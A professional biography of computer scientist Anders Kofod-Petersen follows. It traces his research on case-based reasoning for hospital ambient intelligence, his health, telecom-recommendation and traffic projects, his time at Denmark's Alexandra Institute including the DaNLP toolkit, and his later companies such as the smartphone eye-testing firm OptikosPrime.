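# Anders Kofod-Petersen: a professional biography

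## Education and research on case-based reasoning at NTNU, 2002 to 2011

Anders Kofod-Petersen is a computer scientist and a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. On his NTNU staff page, *Anders Kofod-Petersen*, he gives his primary occupation as PiedBoeuf, his own company, where he works on applying artificial intelligence in industry. He was formerly deputy director of the Alexandra Institute, a Danish technology institute. Aha and Lieber (2017) list him under both NTNU and the institute, as a workshop chair of that year's International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning in Trondheim. He still lists "knowledge-intensive case-based reasoning", his interest from his doctoral years, first among his research interests on the staff page.

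Kofod-Petersen began his research with robots. In his master's thesis, *Adaptive Behaviour Based Robotics using On-Board Genetic Programming* (2002), he set out to evolve the control program of an autonomous robot while the robot was running. Genetic programming starts with a population of candidate programs, scores each one on the task, and breeds the next generation by recombining parts of the better ones. He wrote that most people in the field preferred to evolve neural networks, did all or most of the work in simulation, and had largely neglected genetic programming because it was slow. He tried writing each program as a linear sequence instead of the usual tree, to find out whether this made evolution on board the robot feasible.

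Nordin and Banzhaf (1996), in *An On-Line Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot*, had already used genetic programming to control a small robot in real time, and Kofod-Petersen planned to compare his results only with theirs. Keith Downing supervised the 111-page thesis. Its abstract describes the aim and method but not the results. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Anders Kofod-Petersen* lists the degree as Cand. Scient., a Norwegian science degree at master's level.

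Kofod-Petersen's doctoral topic came out of AmbieSense, an EU project to push guidance and selected information to travellers. He co-wrote its 2003 architecture report, which the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF published. The project was in the field of ambient intelligence, in which computing built into everyday surroundings senses a situation and offers help without being asked. Such systems need context awareness, the ability to decide what to do using facts such as place, time, people present and current activity. In *Contextualised Ambient Intelligence through Case-Based Reasoning* (2006), Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt complained that most systems of the day fell well short of this. They wrote that designers treated context as little more than location, and that the systems reacted to it by stimulus and response.

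The early work from AmbieSense had not progressed much further. In 2005, Kofod-Petersen and his colleague Marius Mikalsen reported a test that also covered only stimulus-response behaviour, largely because nobody had collected enough descriptions of real situations for a program to reason from.

He received his doctorate in 2007 with the thesis *A Case-Based Approach to Realising Ambient Intelligence among Agents*. NTNU's list of students Agnar Aamodt supervised gives the degree as Dr. Scient., an older Norwegian doctorate in the sciences, and Aamodt as main supervisor. The "agents" are separate pieces of software that each do one job and pass on their results. He and Aamodt described how they meant the approach to work in papers published around the thesis.

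### The case-based reasoning cycle and CREEK

Case-based reasoning (CBR) means solving a new problem by finding a similar past case, adapting its solution, testing it and storing the result. Aamodt and Enric Plaza described this process in 1994 as a four-step cycle, and the field adopted their description. In *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (2008), Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt adapted the cycle to ambient intelligence, where the problem is to work out what is happening in a room.

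The first step is to *retrieve*. The program receives a description of the new situation and searches its store for the past situation most like it. It then *reuses* what the store holds about that past situation, above all what the people in it were trying to achieve, as a provisional reading of the new one. To *revise* is to test that reading and repair it if it turns out wrong. Finally the program *retains* the corrected situation as a new case, so the next search has one more precedent to draw on. (Much later, Kofod-Petersen would use the method as an example when he talked about casework in public offices.)

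Kofod-Petersen and colleagues distinguish cases from rules, though a case is a bit like a very long rule, with the description as the "if" and the solution as the "then". A rule is a general pattern that applies only on an exact match, while a case records one particular episode and needs to match only in part. Rules are also small, independent and consistent with each other, whereas cases can be large and can repeat one another.

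The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Many CBR programs compare surface features one by one, such as whether two situations occur in the same room or at the same hour. Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt found this approach in earlier systems for smart homes and comparison shopping, and thought it too poor a basis for reasoning about context. CREEK, the system they used, goes back to Aamodt's 1991 doctoral thesis and adds a model of general knowledge about the domain. The model is a semantic network, in which named relations connect concepts. For example, a particular nurse is an instance of "nurse", and a particular room is an instance of "doctor's office", which is a kind of "location".

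The cases are part of the same network, which is what "knowledge-intensive" means here. Two descriptions with different wording can still match if a path through the network connects them. People have to build the network and describe the first cases by hand before the program can do anything. Comparing cases this way also takes computing time, although Kofod-Petersen and colleagues say that it often finds more relevant cases.

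Today's learned models work in almost the opposite way. They form their internal representations by training on large amounts of data, and nobody writes the concepts down or can simply look up why two inputs count as alike. Aamodt's own group later moved some way in that direction. His *Selected Publications* includes a 2019 paper on learning similarity measures from data and a 2021 paper that applies siamese networks, neural networks that learn to compare pairs, to fish farming.

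### Modelling a hospital ward

Kofod-Petersen did much of the work of choosing the network's concepts with Jörg Cassens, another of Aamodt's doctoral students, who finished in 2008. The intended users were now hospital staff with handheld assistants, rather than the travellers of AmbieSense. In *Using Activity Theory to Model Context Awareness*, Cassens and Kofod-Petersen (2006) used activity theory to structure the general model of context and to assess what an observer recorded at a real workplace. Activity theory is a tradition in psychology that goes back to Lev Vygotsky and looks at what people do through their goals, their tools and the community they work in.

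The finished model divided context into five parts: personal facts about the user, the task, the user's social role, the time and place (together with the community the user belongs to), and the people and objects nearby. The designers took the vocabulary of roles, artefacts and communities from activity theory. They could use it to record, for example, that a nurse was present as group leader or that a patient chart could supply the medication plan.

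In the summer of 2005, a medical student spent a month following staff in two wards at St. Olav Hospital in Trondheim. For each situation, the student noted the room, the people and their roles, the patient concerned, the time, and what information passed from which source to whom. The student recorded 163 situations in gastroenterology and 197 in cardiology. The cardiology situations, from four physicians, fell into eight types, which Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt counted as follows.

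| Type of situation | Number observed |
|---|---|
| Pre-ward round | 66 |
| Ward round | 65 |
| Post-work | 30 |
| Examination | 19 |
| Pre-discharge | 6 |
| Pre-pre-ward round | 5 |
| Discharge meeting | 4 |
| Heart meeting | 2 |

A pre-ward round is the morning meeting in which the physician on duty and the nurse in charge review the patients and decide the day's treatment. The researchers counted the discussion of each patient as a separate situation.

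They worked through one of these as an example. The program receives an unlabelled situation and has to infer what the people in it are doing. A physician and a nurse are in a doctor's office at 9:15. The physician is responsible for the patient, the nurse is group leader, and they can use a patient list, a patient chart and the hospital's patient administration system. CREEK searches its cases and returns one with the same physician, nurse, office and roles at 9:10, with a matching strength of 88%. That case is labelled "pre-ward round" and has the goal "evaluate treatment", so the program assigns the same goal to the new situation.

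A second program, the decomposer, then breaks the goal into tasks. Evaluating treatment has five tasks: get the patient's name, get any changes since yesterday, go through the medication, get new test results, and note changes in treatment. For each task, the decomposer looks for a source among the people and things present. The stored meeting had an electronic patient record but the new meeting does not, so the decomposer offers the chart and the administration system as sources for the test results.

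This is weak evidence, because the two situations involve the same room and people, and their clock times are only five minutes apart. The paper itself calls the match "no big surprise". It also compares the plan with what the student had observed and says the plan "easily encompasses" it. The paper's own lists don't quite support that. In the real meeting the nurse reported the result of a blood sample, but the plan did not include the nurse as a source of test results. The other four tasks do fit.

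### The 2009 evaluation

The 2006 paper also contained the design for a test. Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt took the cardiology situations that involved one consultant physician, labelled about two-thirds of them by hand and stored these as cases. The remaining third was for testing whether the program could classify a new situation, identify the right sequence of actions and execute it.

In *Case-Based Reasoning for Situation-Aware Ambient Intelligence*, Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt (2009) reported a test of an implementation in the hospital ward domain. According to the abstract, the reasoner "performs at an acceptable level" despite some issues with the implementation. The abstract contains no accuracy figure, definition of "acceptable" or description of the issues. It therefore supports the claim that the method worked to some degree on ward data, but not a comparison with any other method.

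If the 2009 test used the same ward observations, their uneven distribution affects how much a good score would mean. Two kinds of round account for 131 of the 197 cardiology situations. A program that always answered "pre-ward round" would be right a third of the time, and one that correctly identified only the two kinds of round would reach 66%. The data include only two heart meetings and four discharge meetings, hardly enough to learn those types from, let alone test them on.

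A student with a notebook, rather than sensors, supplied the descriptions. Hardware could detect the room, the time and the people present, but Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt conceded that it was debatable whether it could detect people's roles, or the identity of a patient who might not be in the room. They set this aside as an engineering problem, which seems fair for a test of the reasoning alone.

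They also left the last step of the cycle open, at least for a system in daily use. To learn from a new situation, the program needs feedback on whether it interpreted the situation correctly. Asking the staff is technically the easiest option but interrupts their work, while inferring the answer from their behaviour is less intrusive but probably the most complicated option. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Challenges in Case-Based Reasoning for Context Awareness in Ambient Intelligent Systems*, Kofod-Petersen wrote that using CBR in such settings raises challenges already well known from CBR in general.

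### Explanations for the user

Kofod-Petersen also worked with Cassens on explanation. People who get help from an ambient intelligent system without asking for it may well wonder why. In *Explanations and Case-Based Reasoning in Ambient Intelligent Systems*, Cassens and Kofod-Petersen argued that such a system must be able to build trust, and that explaining its own behaviour is one of the most important ways to do so. They wanted explanation to guide the design from the start. A system designed to give its users reasons for what it does is called explanation-aware.

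The explanation a user needs depends on what they want to know. *Explanations and Context in Ambient Intelligent Systems* (Kofod-Petersen and Cassens, 2007) combined explanations with context to meet these different needs. A physician might ask why the system classified a meeting as a ward round, or accept that it was one and ask why the system then fetched the blood tests. The system also needs a kind of explanation for its own use, since recognising a situation involves finding a coherent account of the facts.

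In 2005, Frode Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt made a finer division, naming five goals that an explanation can serve. The user may want to understand how the system reached its answer (transparency), why the answer is a good one (justification), why a question the system asks is important (relevance), what a concept means (conceptualisation) or the subject itself (learning).

Kofod-Petersen and colleagues showed in 2008 how CREEK supported three of these. It supports transparency by drawing the paths that connect the new case to the old one, so the user can see that both involve the same nurse, the same two roles and similar times. It supports conceptualisation by letting the user browse the network. A user who starts from the code "SPL8" finds that it stands for a nurse whose role is group leader, and that nurses use information about family and social issues that patients can supply.

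Justification applies when two things match without being identical. In the example, one situation took place at 10:02 and the other at 10:40. A user who asks why these count as close learns that CREEK rates them 95% similar, given that times in the data run from 9:50 to 16:10. The figure is a little off because CREEK stored clock times as whole numbers, so 10:02 became 1002 and an hour counted as 100 units. In real minutes the gap is 38 out of 380, which on a plain linear scale would give 90%. An outsider can find this error only because CREEK provides the justification. According to a footnote, the representation is incorrect but sufficient for matching, and it probably is sufficient.

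All three kinds of support let the user see the structure that the program actually used, which is a considerable merit. But a busy physician might not want to read a semantic network. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues note that showing the reasoning trace can even be counterproductive, and that people deal with an ambient system mainly through its behaviour, so explanations would need channels other than a computer display. They left those channels and the relevance goal for later, and thought the learning goal was important mainly for tutoring systems.

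Kofod-Petersen continued to work on the subject until 2011. That year he and Cassens published two papers that used problem frames, a technique for analysing software requirements, to model explanations and the knowledge they need. With Marvin Bredal Lillehaug and Thomas Roth-Berghofer, he described an explanation-aware version of myCBR, a tool for building CBR systems. NTNU also lists a lighter 2011 piece with Glenn Rune Strandbråten on using case-based reasoning to assemble armies in the tabletop game Warhammer Fantasy Battle.

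## Applied research in health, commerce and traffic, 2009 to 2019

After his doctorate, Kofod-Petersen worked increasingly on systems for patients at home, phone customers and road authorities. He did part of this work at SINTEF, which had published the AmbieSense report. *Ambient Assistive Technology Considered Harmful* (2013), which he wrote with Yngve Dahl, Babak Farshchian and three others, gives his affiliation as SINTEF ICT, the organisation's information technology division in Trondheim. It is less clear how long he worked at SINTEF. NTNU lists six SINTEF reports under his name, two from 2002 and 2003 and four from 2009 to 2013, but people can co-write a report without being on the staff.

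In 2009 Kofod-Petersen and Farshchian evaluated Helsebiblioteket, Norway's online health library. In 2012 he reported with Ingrid Svagård and Dag Ausen on a first trial of welfare technology in the homes of three people in Trondheim. A 2013 report covered technology for more efficient home care.

By 2017 his main job was in Denmark. A biography from that year by NordForsk, a Nordic research organisation, describes him as deputy director of the Alexandra Institute and adjunct professor in applied artificial intelligence at NTNU. An adjunct professor, known in Norway as professor II, works part-time and has a main job elsewhere. The title "Professor" on NTNU's staff page probably refers to the same kind of post, since the page gives his own company as his primary occupation.

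Neither source gives a date for the appointment. He was co-supervising an NTNU master's thesis by 2012, and a 2014 paper lists him under the university's computer science department, but neither shows his rank. The staff page lists one course, "Saving the planet whilst making money with Artificial Intelligence".

### Monitoring patients at home

ESUMS was a system for following patients after they left hospital. Kofod-Petersen was the eighth of nine authors on the main paper and also co-wrote a 2012 report on the project's risks. The patient wore a sensor device, a mobile phone gathered its readings, and a server connected the phone to a PC program for the nurses (Strisland, Svagård and colleagues, *ESUMS*, 2013). The device measured heart rate, skin temperature, activity and posture at the chest. The project tested the device's accuracy on 12 healthy volunteers, according to *Development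 of a wearable multisensor device enabling continuous monitoring of vital signs* (2014).

Five patients with congestive heart failure then tried the whole system with their nurses. Strisland and colleagues concluded that the patients could use it and that it gave the nurses a better basis for following them up. However, *A Usability Study of a Mobile Monitoring System for Congestive Heart Failure* (2014), a follow-up that is not on NTNU's list of Kofod-Petersen's work, reports that the smartphones were too complicated for the patients to operate, although the nurses found the measurements useful and three of the five patients liked seeing their own data.

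These conclusions are somewhat inconsistent. The wearable part is described as "easy to use" in the 2014 paper on the device, so perhaps the patients managed the sensor belt but struggled with the phone. A trial with five patients is too small to show that monitoring keeps people healthier or out of hospital, though it can reveal a bad interface.

### The case against assistive technology

In the same year as the ESUMS paper, Kofod-Petersen co-wrote a critique of its field, ambient assistive technology, which applies ambient intelligence to care, mostly for older people. In it, Dahl and colleagues observed that most of these products manage risk, such as GPS trackers, fall detectors and systems that monitor heart rate or breathing. ESUMS is a system of the last kind.

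The argument starts from two models of disability. In the medical model, disability comes from a condition in the person, which professionals treat or control. The social model separates impairment, a bodily defect, from disability, the gap between what a person can do and what the surroundings demand. A ramp can therefore reduce disability without changing the impairment. Dahl and colleagues thought that elderly care had been moving towards the social model for decades, while its technology still reflected the medical one.

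The next step is the premise that technology is not neutral. Designers build values into a device, and these affect how people behave whatever the user intends. You can hammer in a nail with a revolver, but its design favours another use. On this view, a monitoring system also favours a certain way of seeing the person it monitors, which leads Dahl and colleagues to three possible harms:

- **Caregivers may see the disease instead of the person.** Someone who follows a wandering dementia patient by GPS may stop asking why the patient wanders.
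- **The person may lose agency.** A conventional tracker sends information to caregivers but gives its wearer no way to solve the problem alone.
- **The equipment may intrude on daily life.** People have to remember to wear it and charge it, and perhaps rearrange their homes around it. It can then cause "excess disability", meaning difficulties that don't come from the illness itself.

The argument rests on theory and earlier literature, and the paper contains no measurements of harm. Dahl and colleagues describe technology as "an autonomous force on users", but their conclusion follows from the weaker claim that designers decide what caregivers see and what patients can do. The obvious objection is that an undetected fall is harmful too, and that monitoring may be what allows someone to stay at home. They grant that safety might justify some adaptation by the patient, but they don't weigh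 the two sides.

ESUMS gives some support to both. Three patients liked having access to their own readings, so monitoring doesn't have to leave people passive. But the unusable phones were a case of technology adding a difficulty that heart failure had not caused.

The paper's own design work also complicates its critique. In a project called Trygge spor ("Safe tracks"), the researchers held workshops with people with mild dementia and their families about technology for walking outdoors safely. The participants wanted a device they could operate themselves, with relatives as a backup when safety was at stake. But some accepted remote monitoring, largely because it would spare their families worry. Despite its title, the paper is therefore best read as an objection to designing for caregivers alone.

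Kofod-Petersen's alternative was Co-Living, a mobile system that recommended social activities to older people. It matched their interests with events from the municipality and could suggest, for example, going to a dance class with a particular person who also enjoyed dancing. Users could invite each other or publish their own events. Residents of a Dutch retirement home and older people living at home in Norway were trying it in 2013. Dahl and colleagues mention preliminary reports of a good reception but give no figures.

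### A pain map for cancer patients

The pain map was closer to what the critique recommended, because it relied on patients' own reports. Patients mark on a drawing of the body where it hurts and how much. The map was the doctoral project of Ellen Andreassen Jaatun, a physician at NTNU, who worked on it with Dagny Faksvåg Haugen, a fellow physician.

Most of the quantitative results come from the first computer version, which Jaatun and Haugen developed without Kofod-Petersen. In *Development and Testing of a Computerized Pain Body Map*, Andreassen Jaatun, Hjermstad and colleagues (2014) first consulted 22 pain experts and 28 patients about the design. They then tested the map on 533 patients with advanced cancer at 17 centres in eight countries. Of these, 85% completed it as intended, and most of the faulty markings were due to software problems. In a separate comparison, 92 patients filled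 in both paper and computer maps. The markings were identical for 70% of the patients and completely different for four.

Kofod-Petersen joined Jaatun, Haugen and Dahl for the next version. In *An Improved Digital Pain Body Map* (Jaatun, Haugen and colleagues, 2013), they described how the move from paper to laptop to iPad affected patients' use of the map and how easily health workers could read the result. The iPad and repeated redesign around users produced the most suitable tool. Norwegian SciTech News' *Putting pain on the map* describes a figure seen from the front and the back, on which patients draw their pain in colours from green (0) to red (10). Jaatun told the magazine that 32 patients had tried it since May 2012 and that most felt they could convey their pain better. Very sick patients could find a touch screen much easier to use than a mouse.

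The team continued with several rounds of usability testing. In *Designing a reliable pain drawing tool*, Jaatun, Haugen and colleagues (2015) reported that they had solved problems affecting the sickest and frailest patients, and added a web-based system that let clinicians see the drawings. They considered a list of design suggestions their main contribution. Jaatun completed her thesis, *User-centered development of a computerized pain body map*, in 2016.

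Another paper Kofod-Petersen co-wrote, *Users' perceptions on digital visualization of neuropathic cancer-related pain* (2017), describes a version of the map adapted to pain from nerve damage, with a separate interface for health workers. Patients and staff both thought it had the potential to improve pain management. Finding out whether it leads to better pain relief would require comparing patients who use it with patients who don't.

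In *Advanced Healthcare Services Enabled by a Computerized Pain Body Map* (2016), the map's developers conceded that current digital maps "do not really offer any more functionality" than paper ones, though they saw a working digital map as a precondition for later innovations. The field hasn't settled on one design since. *Types, method, and mode of implementation of pain/symptom maps*, a 2025 plan for a literature review, still notes a strong need for a standardised map.

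### Phone plans for new customers

Kofod-Petersen also applied his work on recommendations to commerce. Hai Thanh Nguyen and Kofod-Petersen (2014), in *Using Multi-armed Bandit to Solve Cold-Start Problems in Recommender Systems at Telco*, examined which price plan a phone company should offer a new customer. Neither NTNU's page nor NordForsk's biography mentions a job in telecoms, so it is unclear whether he did this work as an employee, a partner or an outside academic.

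A phone company usually can't recommend plans the way a shop recommends books, based on what a customer has already bought, because people normally have one plan at a time and the company knows nothing about a new customer. This lack of history is the "cold start" in the paper's title. Many companies offered a random plan or the most common one, and Nguyen and Kofod-Petersen found that both methods performed poorly.

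They proposed using a multi-armed bandit instead. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Every coin the gambler spends on testing a new machine is a coin not spent on the best one so far, but a gambler who never tests may miss a better machine. For phone plans, the method works roughly like this:

1. Offer each plan to a few customers and record how many accept.
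2. For the next customer, choose between the plan with the best record and a plan that few customers have seen.
3. Record the response, update that plan's acceptance rate and repeat.

Bandit methods differ mainly in the second step. The simplest method offers a random plan to a fixed share of customers, say one in ten, and the best plan so far to everyone else. Another standard rule, the upper confidence bound, scores each plan by its acceptance rate plus an uncertainty bonus, √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of offers so far and *n* is the number for that plan.

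Suppose 27 of 90 customers accepted plan A (30%) and 2 of 10 accepted plan B (20%). The rule adds a bonus of 0.32 to A's rate and 0.96 to B's, which gives scores of 0.62 and 1.16, so the next customer gets B. If B's rate stays at 20%, its bonus shrinks with every offer, and the rule returns to A after about 44 more customers. That is a lot of customers to offer the worse plan, although ten offers were too few to rule B out.

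A basic bandit finds the plan that new customers in general tend to accept. To find the best plan for a particular person, it needs some facts about that customer. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) still treats bandits as a standard framework for recommending to users without a history.

Nguyen and Kofod-Petersen also worked with students on the related problem of ranking fashion items using implicit feedback, meaning what shoppers do rather than the ratings they give. In 2015 they joined Helge Langseth and two others in using sparse data about online shoppers' visits to predict what the shoppers would do. Langseth was a regular collaborator. He and Kofod-Petersen had written about recommendations for tourists in 2010 and 2011, and with Aamodt they had used case-based reasoning to explain Bayesian networks, which are models of how probabilities depend on each other.

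### Traffic lights and the last listed papers

Kofod-Petersen also kept working on case-based reasoning. With Aamodt and Jo Skjermo, he advised Ole Johan Andersen on a master's thesis about traffic lights, *How Case-based Reasoning can be used to predict and improve Traffic Flow* (2012). Andersen, Aamodt and Kofod-Petersen turned the work into a conference paper, *Case-Based Reasoning for Improving Traffic Flow in Urban Intersections* (2014). They described improving signal plans, which set when each stream of traffic gets a green light, as a cheap alternative to building roads.

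The cases came from historical vehicle counts at an intersection in Trondheim. The program used them to predict traffic and then calculated a signal plan to suit it. An evolutionary algorithm, related to the genetic programming in Kofod-Petersen's master's thesis, determined how much weight to give the cases.

The researchers tested the plans in Aimsun, a traffic simulator used by the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, and judged them satisfactory in a variety of scenarios. As with the hospital ward study, the abstract does not define "satisfactory". It gives no waiting times and does not compare the plans with the one already in use at the intersection, so it supports the idea as a prototype but little more. There was little similar work for comparison. In *An immune memory inspired case-based reasoning system to control interrupted flow*, Louati, Elkosantini and colleagues (2019) could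 still identify only a few earlier attempts to control traffic this way.

The publication list on his NTNU page ends with two papers from 2019, both from that year's case-based reasoning conference and its workshops. *A CBR-ANN hybrid for dynamic environments*, written with Sondre Steinsland Hegdal, combined case-based reasoning with an artificial neural network for settings that change. *Lazy learned screening for efficient recruitment*, written with Erik Espenakk and Magnus Johan Knalstad, was about screening job applicants. In machine learning, a "lazy" learner, such as a case-based reasoning system, stores its examples and generalises only when a new one arrives.

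## The Alexandra Institute and his own companies, about 2016 to 2026

By 2019, when the last papers on his NTNU list came out, Kofod-Petersen had been deputy director of the Alexandra Institute for at least two years. Kristensen and Nielsen, two of the institute's software architects, write in their presentation *AI-assisteret udvikling* that it dates from 1999, specialises in IT and has offices in Aarhus and Copenhagen. Aarhus University's research foundation owns the institute. Alexandra Instituttet's *Whistleblowerordning* (2024) lists it alongside the foundation's other subsidiaries, which include an investment company, student residences and a country estate.

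The Alexandra Institute is also a GTS institute, a research and technology company that helps businesses use research. Denmark has seven of these institutes, all not-for-profit, and the Ministry of Higher Education and Science must approve each one, according to GTS, their joint association.

Firms can buy services from a GTS institute or join projects partly funded by others. The ministry also pays for some work through performance contracts. The government page *Infrastructure between research and industry* on ufsn.dk gives the example of Mercon, a small company that makes sensor systems to warn about worn-out roads. Mercon's chief executive, Ulrik Merrild, says "the Alexandra Institute is our R&D department".

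Kofod-Petersen led a much larger joint project, the Danish Center for Big Data Analytics Innovation (DABAI). This partnership between companies and the public sector had a budget of DKK 117 million, of which Innovation Fund Denmark paid 45 million. The figures come from *Dr Anders Kofod-Petersen*, response-ability.tech's speaker page for a 2020 conference. According to the same page, he also managed the institute's Data Science and Engineering Lab, which combined machine learning, connected devices and ordinary software engineering. Kristensen and Nielsen don't list a lab of that name among the institute's current ones.

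The exact date he joined the institute is unclear. NordForsk already called him deputy director in its 2017 biography. NTNU lists a 2016 talk with a Danish title, on data-driven business development, at an event called FinansIT. The talk would fit a job at the institute, but the list doesn't give his employer at the time.

### What he said the job was

Kofod-Petersen described his work in a 2020 interview for the conference's podcast. He said the institute's purpose was to get university research into companies as fast as possible, "preferably yesterday". He called it a private company with a "rubber stamp" from the ministry. It had to make enough profit to pay salaries, but its main aim was for Danish companies to earn more, hire more people and so bring in more tax. He also said that he had first tried to become a chef, and had come to AI because he liked science fiction.

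The institute's only official field was computing, so its projects ranged from drones and churn prediction (predicting which customers a bank or insurer is likely to lose) to art installations that visitors could chat with. It worked with every university in Denmark, most closely with the computer science and engineering departments.

He had once run a consultancy, and joked that its best business model was to build something, send a bill, and send another when the customer called because it had broken. At the institute, it was "actually a success if the customer doesn't call back", because that meant the customer could carry on alone. This required much closer collaboration during the project than ordinary consulting did.

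It's an attractive standard but hard to check, because a customer may also stay silent if nobody ever used the system. Mercon's chief executive was praising almost the opposite arrangement, since a firm that treats the institute as its research department presumably calls often. That may well be better for a company too small to employ researchers.

### AI projects as organisational projects

His most distinctive argument in the interview was that an AI project isn't really an IT project. He compared an ordinary computer to a hammer, because it sits on the desk until somebody presses a key, does one thing and waits again. AI systems, he said, were starting to do work that companies had recently hired people for, such as parts of customer service, and might even ask a person to do something. A company that installs one is in effect taking on a new colleague "made out of silicon", which changes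 who does what.

He told customers who still saw such a project as an IT project that they would do better to give him half the money, keep the other half and do nothing. He said that both sides would be better off and there would be no disaster.

He also used this argument to explain why he employed anthropologists. He said somebody has to mediate between the people in an organisation, and between them and the machine, or the result will be "just another black box in the corner going bing". He compared it to building a house, where you call a plumber and an electrician instead of expecting one person to do everything. He estimated that about 80% of the institute's staff came from the natural sciences. The rest included anthropologists and people with economics backgrounds.

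He criticized both groups. He thought anthropologists knew too little about technology and had traditionally preferred reporting what they observed to recommending what to do about it, though he thought this was improving. In his view, technologists who followed Agile, a method of building software in short rounds, tended to split problems into pieces that were too small and to start work before thinking. He was equally unhappy with the slow alternative he saw in Danish public purchasing, where officials could spend two years writing requirements and suppliers another two building a system that was obsolete by the time it was finished.

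In his doctoral research, he had already relied on a student's notes from hospital wards to understand a workplace before building for it. But he offered no figures on how AI projects fail, and the argument is stronger for some systems than for others. A program that answers customers takes over part of somebody's job. A churn model that produces a weekly list of names is more like the hammer, although the list is useless unless someone is assigned to act on it.

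Kristensen and Nielsen's presentation, from about six years later, supports his main point. A team of three at the institute used AI agents to build a system for registering visitors to the Aarhus office. By their rough estimate, it took 70 hours, where it would previously have taken perhaps 400. The work went so fast that some requirements emerged only after launch. The presenters concluded that writing code was no longer the bottleneck, and that the open problems were who understands the code six months later, how to review it properly and how junior developers learn. These are mostly questions about organisation. The evidence is limited to one small project and the presenters' conversations with other teams.

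### The Danish language repository

Kofod-Petersen's favourite success story in 2020 was a collection of software for natural language processing. Most research in the field dealt with English, and he said Danish industry had more or less nothing a few years earlier. Companies were each building the same basic tools, which he found "completely idiotic if we can do it together". So the institute ran an open-source repository that any company could use.

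He didn't name it, but it was almost certainly DaNLP. The toolkit's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists the Alexandra Institute as maintainer and 2019 as the start of its ministry funding. DaNLP also had the same aim, to make Danish language processing easier for industry to use.

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2021), in *DaNLP*, describe what it contained. There were datasets and trained models for several standard tasks:

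- finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text
- labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on
- analysing how the words in a sentence depend on each other
- working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing
- judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral

Much of the toolkit consisted of wrappers, short pieces of code that let a programmer load different models and datasets with similar commands. The team also trained models and labelled data of its own. To make the best name-finding model, the team took an existing Danish version of BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it further on Danish sentences with the names marked.

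Those marked sentences may be the project's most lasting contribution. spaCy, a widely used language library, had not supported Danish because no open dataset of this kind existed. It added Danish once the team released one, so programmers could benefit without installing DaNLP.

The institute's team also chose resources that companies could use commercially, whereas an earlier Danish toolkit, from 2014, had licence terms that made it unattractive to businesses. Kofod-Petersen still exaggerated slightly when he said there was "more or less" nothing for Danish, since several multilingual toolkits already had some support for it.

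The team talked to about 35 companies and eight government agencies about what they needed. Many wanted better tools for finding names in text and analysing sentiment, so the toolkit began with those. The team worked with Infomedia, a media monitoring company, on finding names in news articles, and with the Danish Broadcasting Corporation on tracking sentiment on its social media.

To get more data on sentiment, the team made a game called Angry Tweets. Players labelled Danish tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and were excluded if they mislabelled a test tweet. People completed the game 114 times. The dataset had 4,921 tweets, of which a single trained annotator labelled 1,727. Where two people had labelled the same tweet, they agreed 65% of the time. That is low for only three options, and it makes a model's score on this data hard to interpret, because some of the answers counted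 as errors will be on tweets that people also disagree about.

The sources don't show that Kofod-Petersen built any of this. The paper's four authors are Amalie Brogaard Pauli, Maria Barrett, Ophélie Lacroix and Rasmus Hvingelby. Barrett was at the IT University of Copenhagen, and the other three did the work at the Alexandra Institute. The acknowledgements include thanks to "the DaNLP team" but don't name him. He was deputy director and ran a lab that worked on machine learning, so he may have had some responsibility for the project, but it isn't clear how much.

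DaNLP had some influence on later work. *ScandEval* (2023), a benchmark for language processing in the Scandinavian languages, cites it. As of October 2026, the newest DaNLP release on PyPI was version 0.1.2, which added three models for hate speech. The software used to upload that release dates from 2021, so the package has probably not been updated for about five years, although developers may have changed the underlying code since. General-purpose language models can now do most of the same tasks from a plain instruction, which has presumably reduced the need for a separate Danish toolkit.

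### His companies since 2021

Kofod-Petersen probably left the institute in 2021. In May he became a partner in a consultancy, Kofod-Petersen Konsult, which closed in December. In August he became director of PiedBoeuf, now his main occupation. These dates come from companydata.dk, a third-party site that republishes company register data. They don't establish when he left, because he already held outside posts while he was deputy director, including a seat on the board of a company called Gains and Pains from January 2019.

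Besides a holding company, the same site lists four companies that he now runs or helps to govern.

| Company | His post | Since | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiedBoeuf | Director | August 2021 | Applies AI in industry |
| OptikosPrime | Managing director | December 2021 | Tests eyesight by smartphone |
| Kora Salus | Chair | July 2025 | Unclear |
| Karma labs | Board member | December 2025 | Unclear |

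His NTNU page confirms the connection with PiedBoeuf but lists no customers or projects. Even less is known about the two newest companies. Ståle Fredlund Husby, who co-founded OptikosPrime with Kofod-Petersen, is also linked to both newer companies, so they may have grown out of the same partnership.

OptikosPrime is much better documented. The profile *OptikosPrime ApS* on the jobs site Built In Boston gives the company's founding year as 2020 and lists 17 employees. Kofod-Petersen chaired the board from February 2021 until he took over as managing director that December.

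The company has two products. VisionCheck, already on sale, uses a phone photo to screen for poor eyesight, so that people with a likely problem can go to an optician. Argus is meant to replace part of the optician's examination. It estimates refraction, which is how the eye focuses light, and uses this to estimate the lens values for a pair of glasses.

In January 2026, OptikosPrime announced that Argus had produced a complete prescription from a single photo taken with an ordinary phone (Salivio, 2026, *Smartphone app claims to deliver full eye prescriptions*). The company said it had designed the system to work in under a minute. Opticians' machines measure the eye under controlled conditions, whereas phone photos are affected by uneven light, unsteady hands and reflections from the cornea. Kofod-Petersen described the work as "two steps forward and one step back". Online glasses retailers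 are interested because their customers currently need an eye test in person. Charities see a use for the system where trained staff and equipment are scarce.

Argus isn't accurate enough for this yet. In *Can Smartphones Replace $25,000 Eye-Testing Gear?*, Koetsier calls it a prototype and reports the company's own figure for its average error, 0.51 dioptres, against a target of 0.25. Dioptres measure lens strength, and opticians usually prescribe in steps of 0.25, so the average error is about two steps. The company is collecting data from Africa and Asia with the charity Sightsavers and working on clinical validation with the Karolinska Institute in Sweden.

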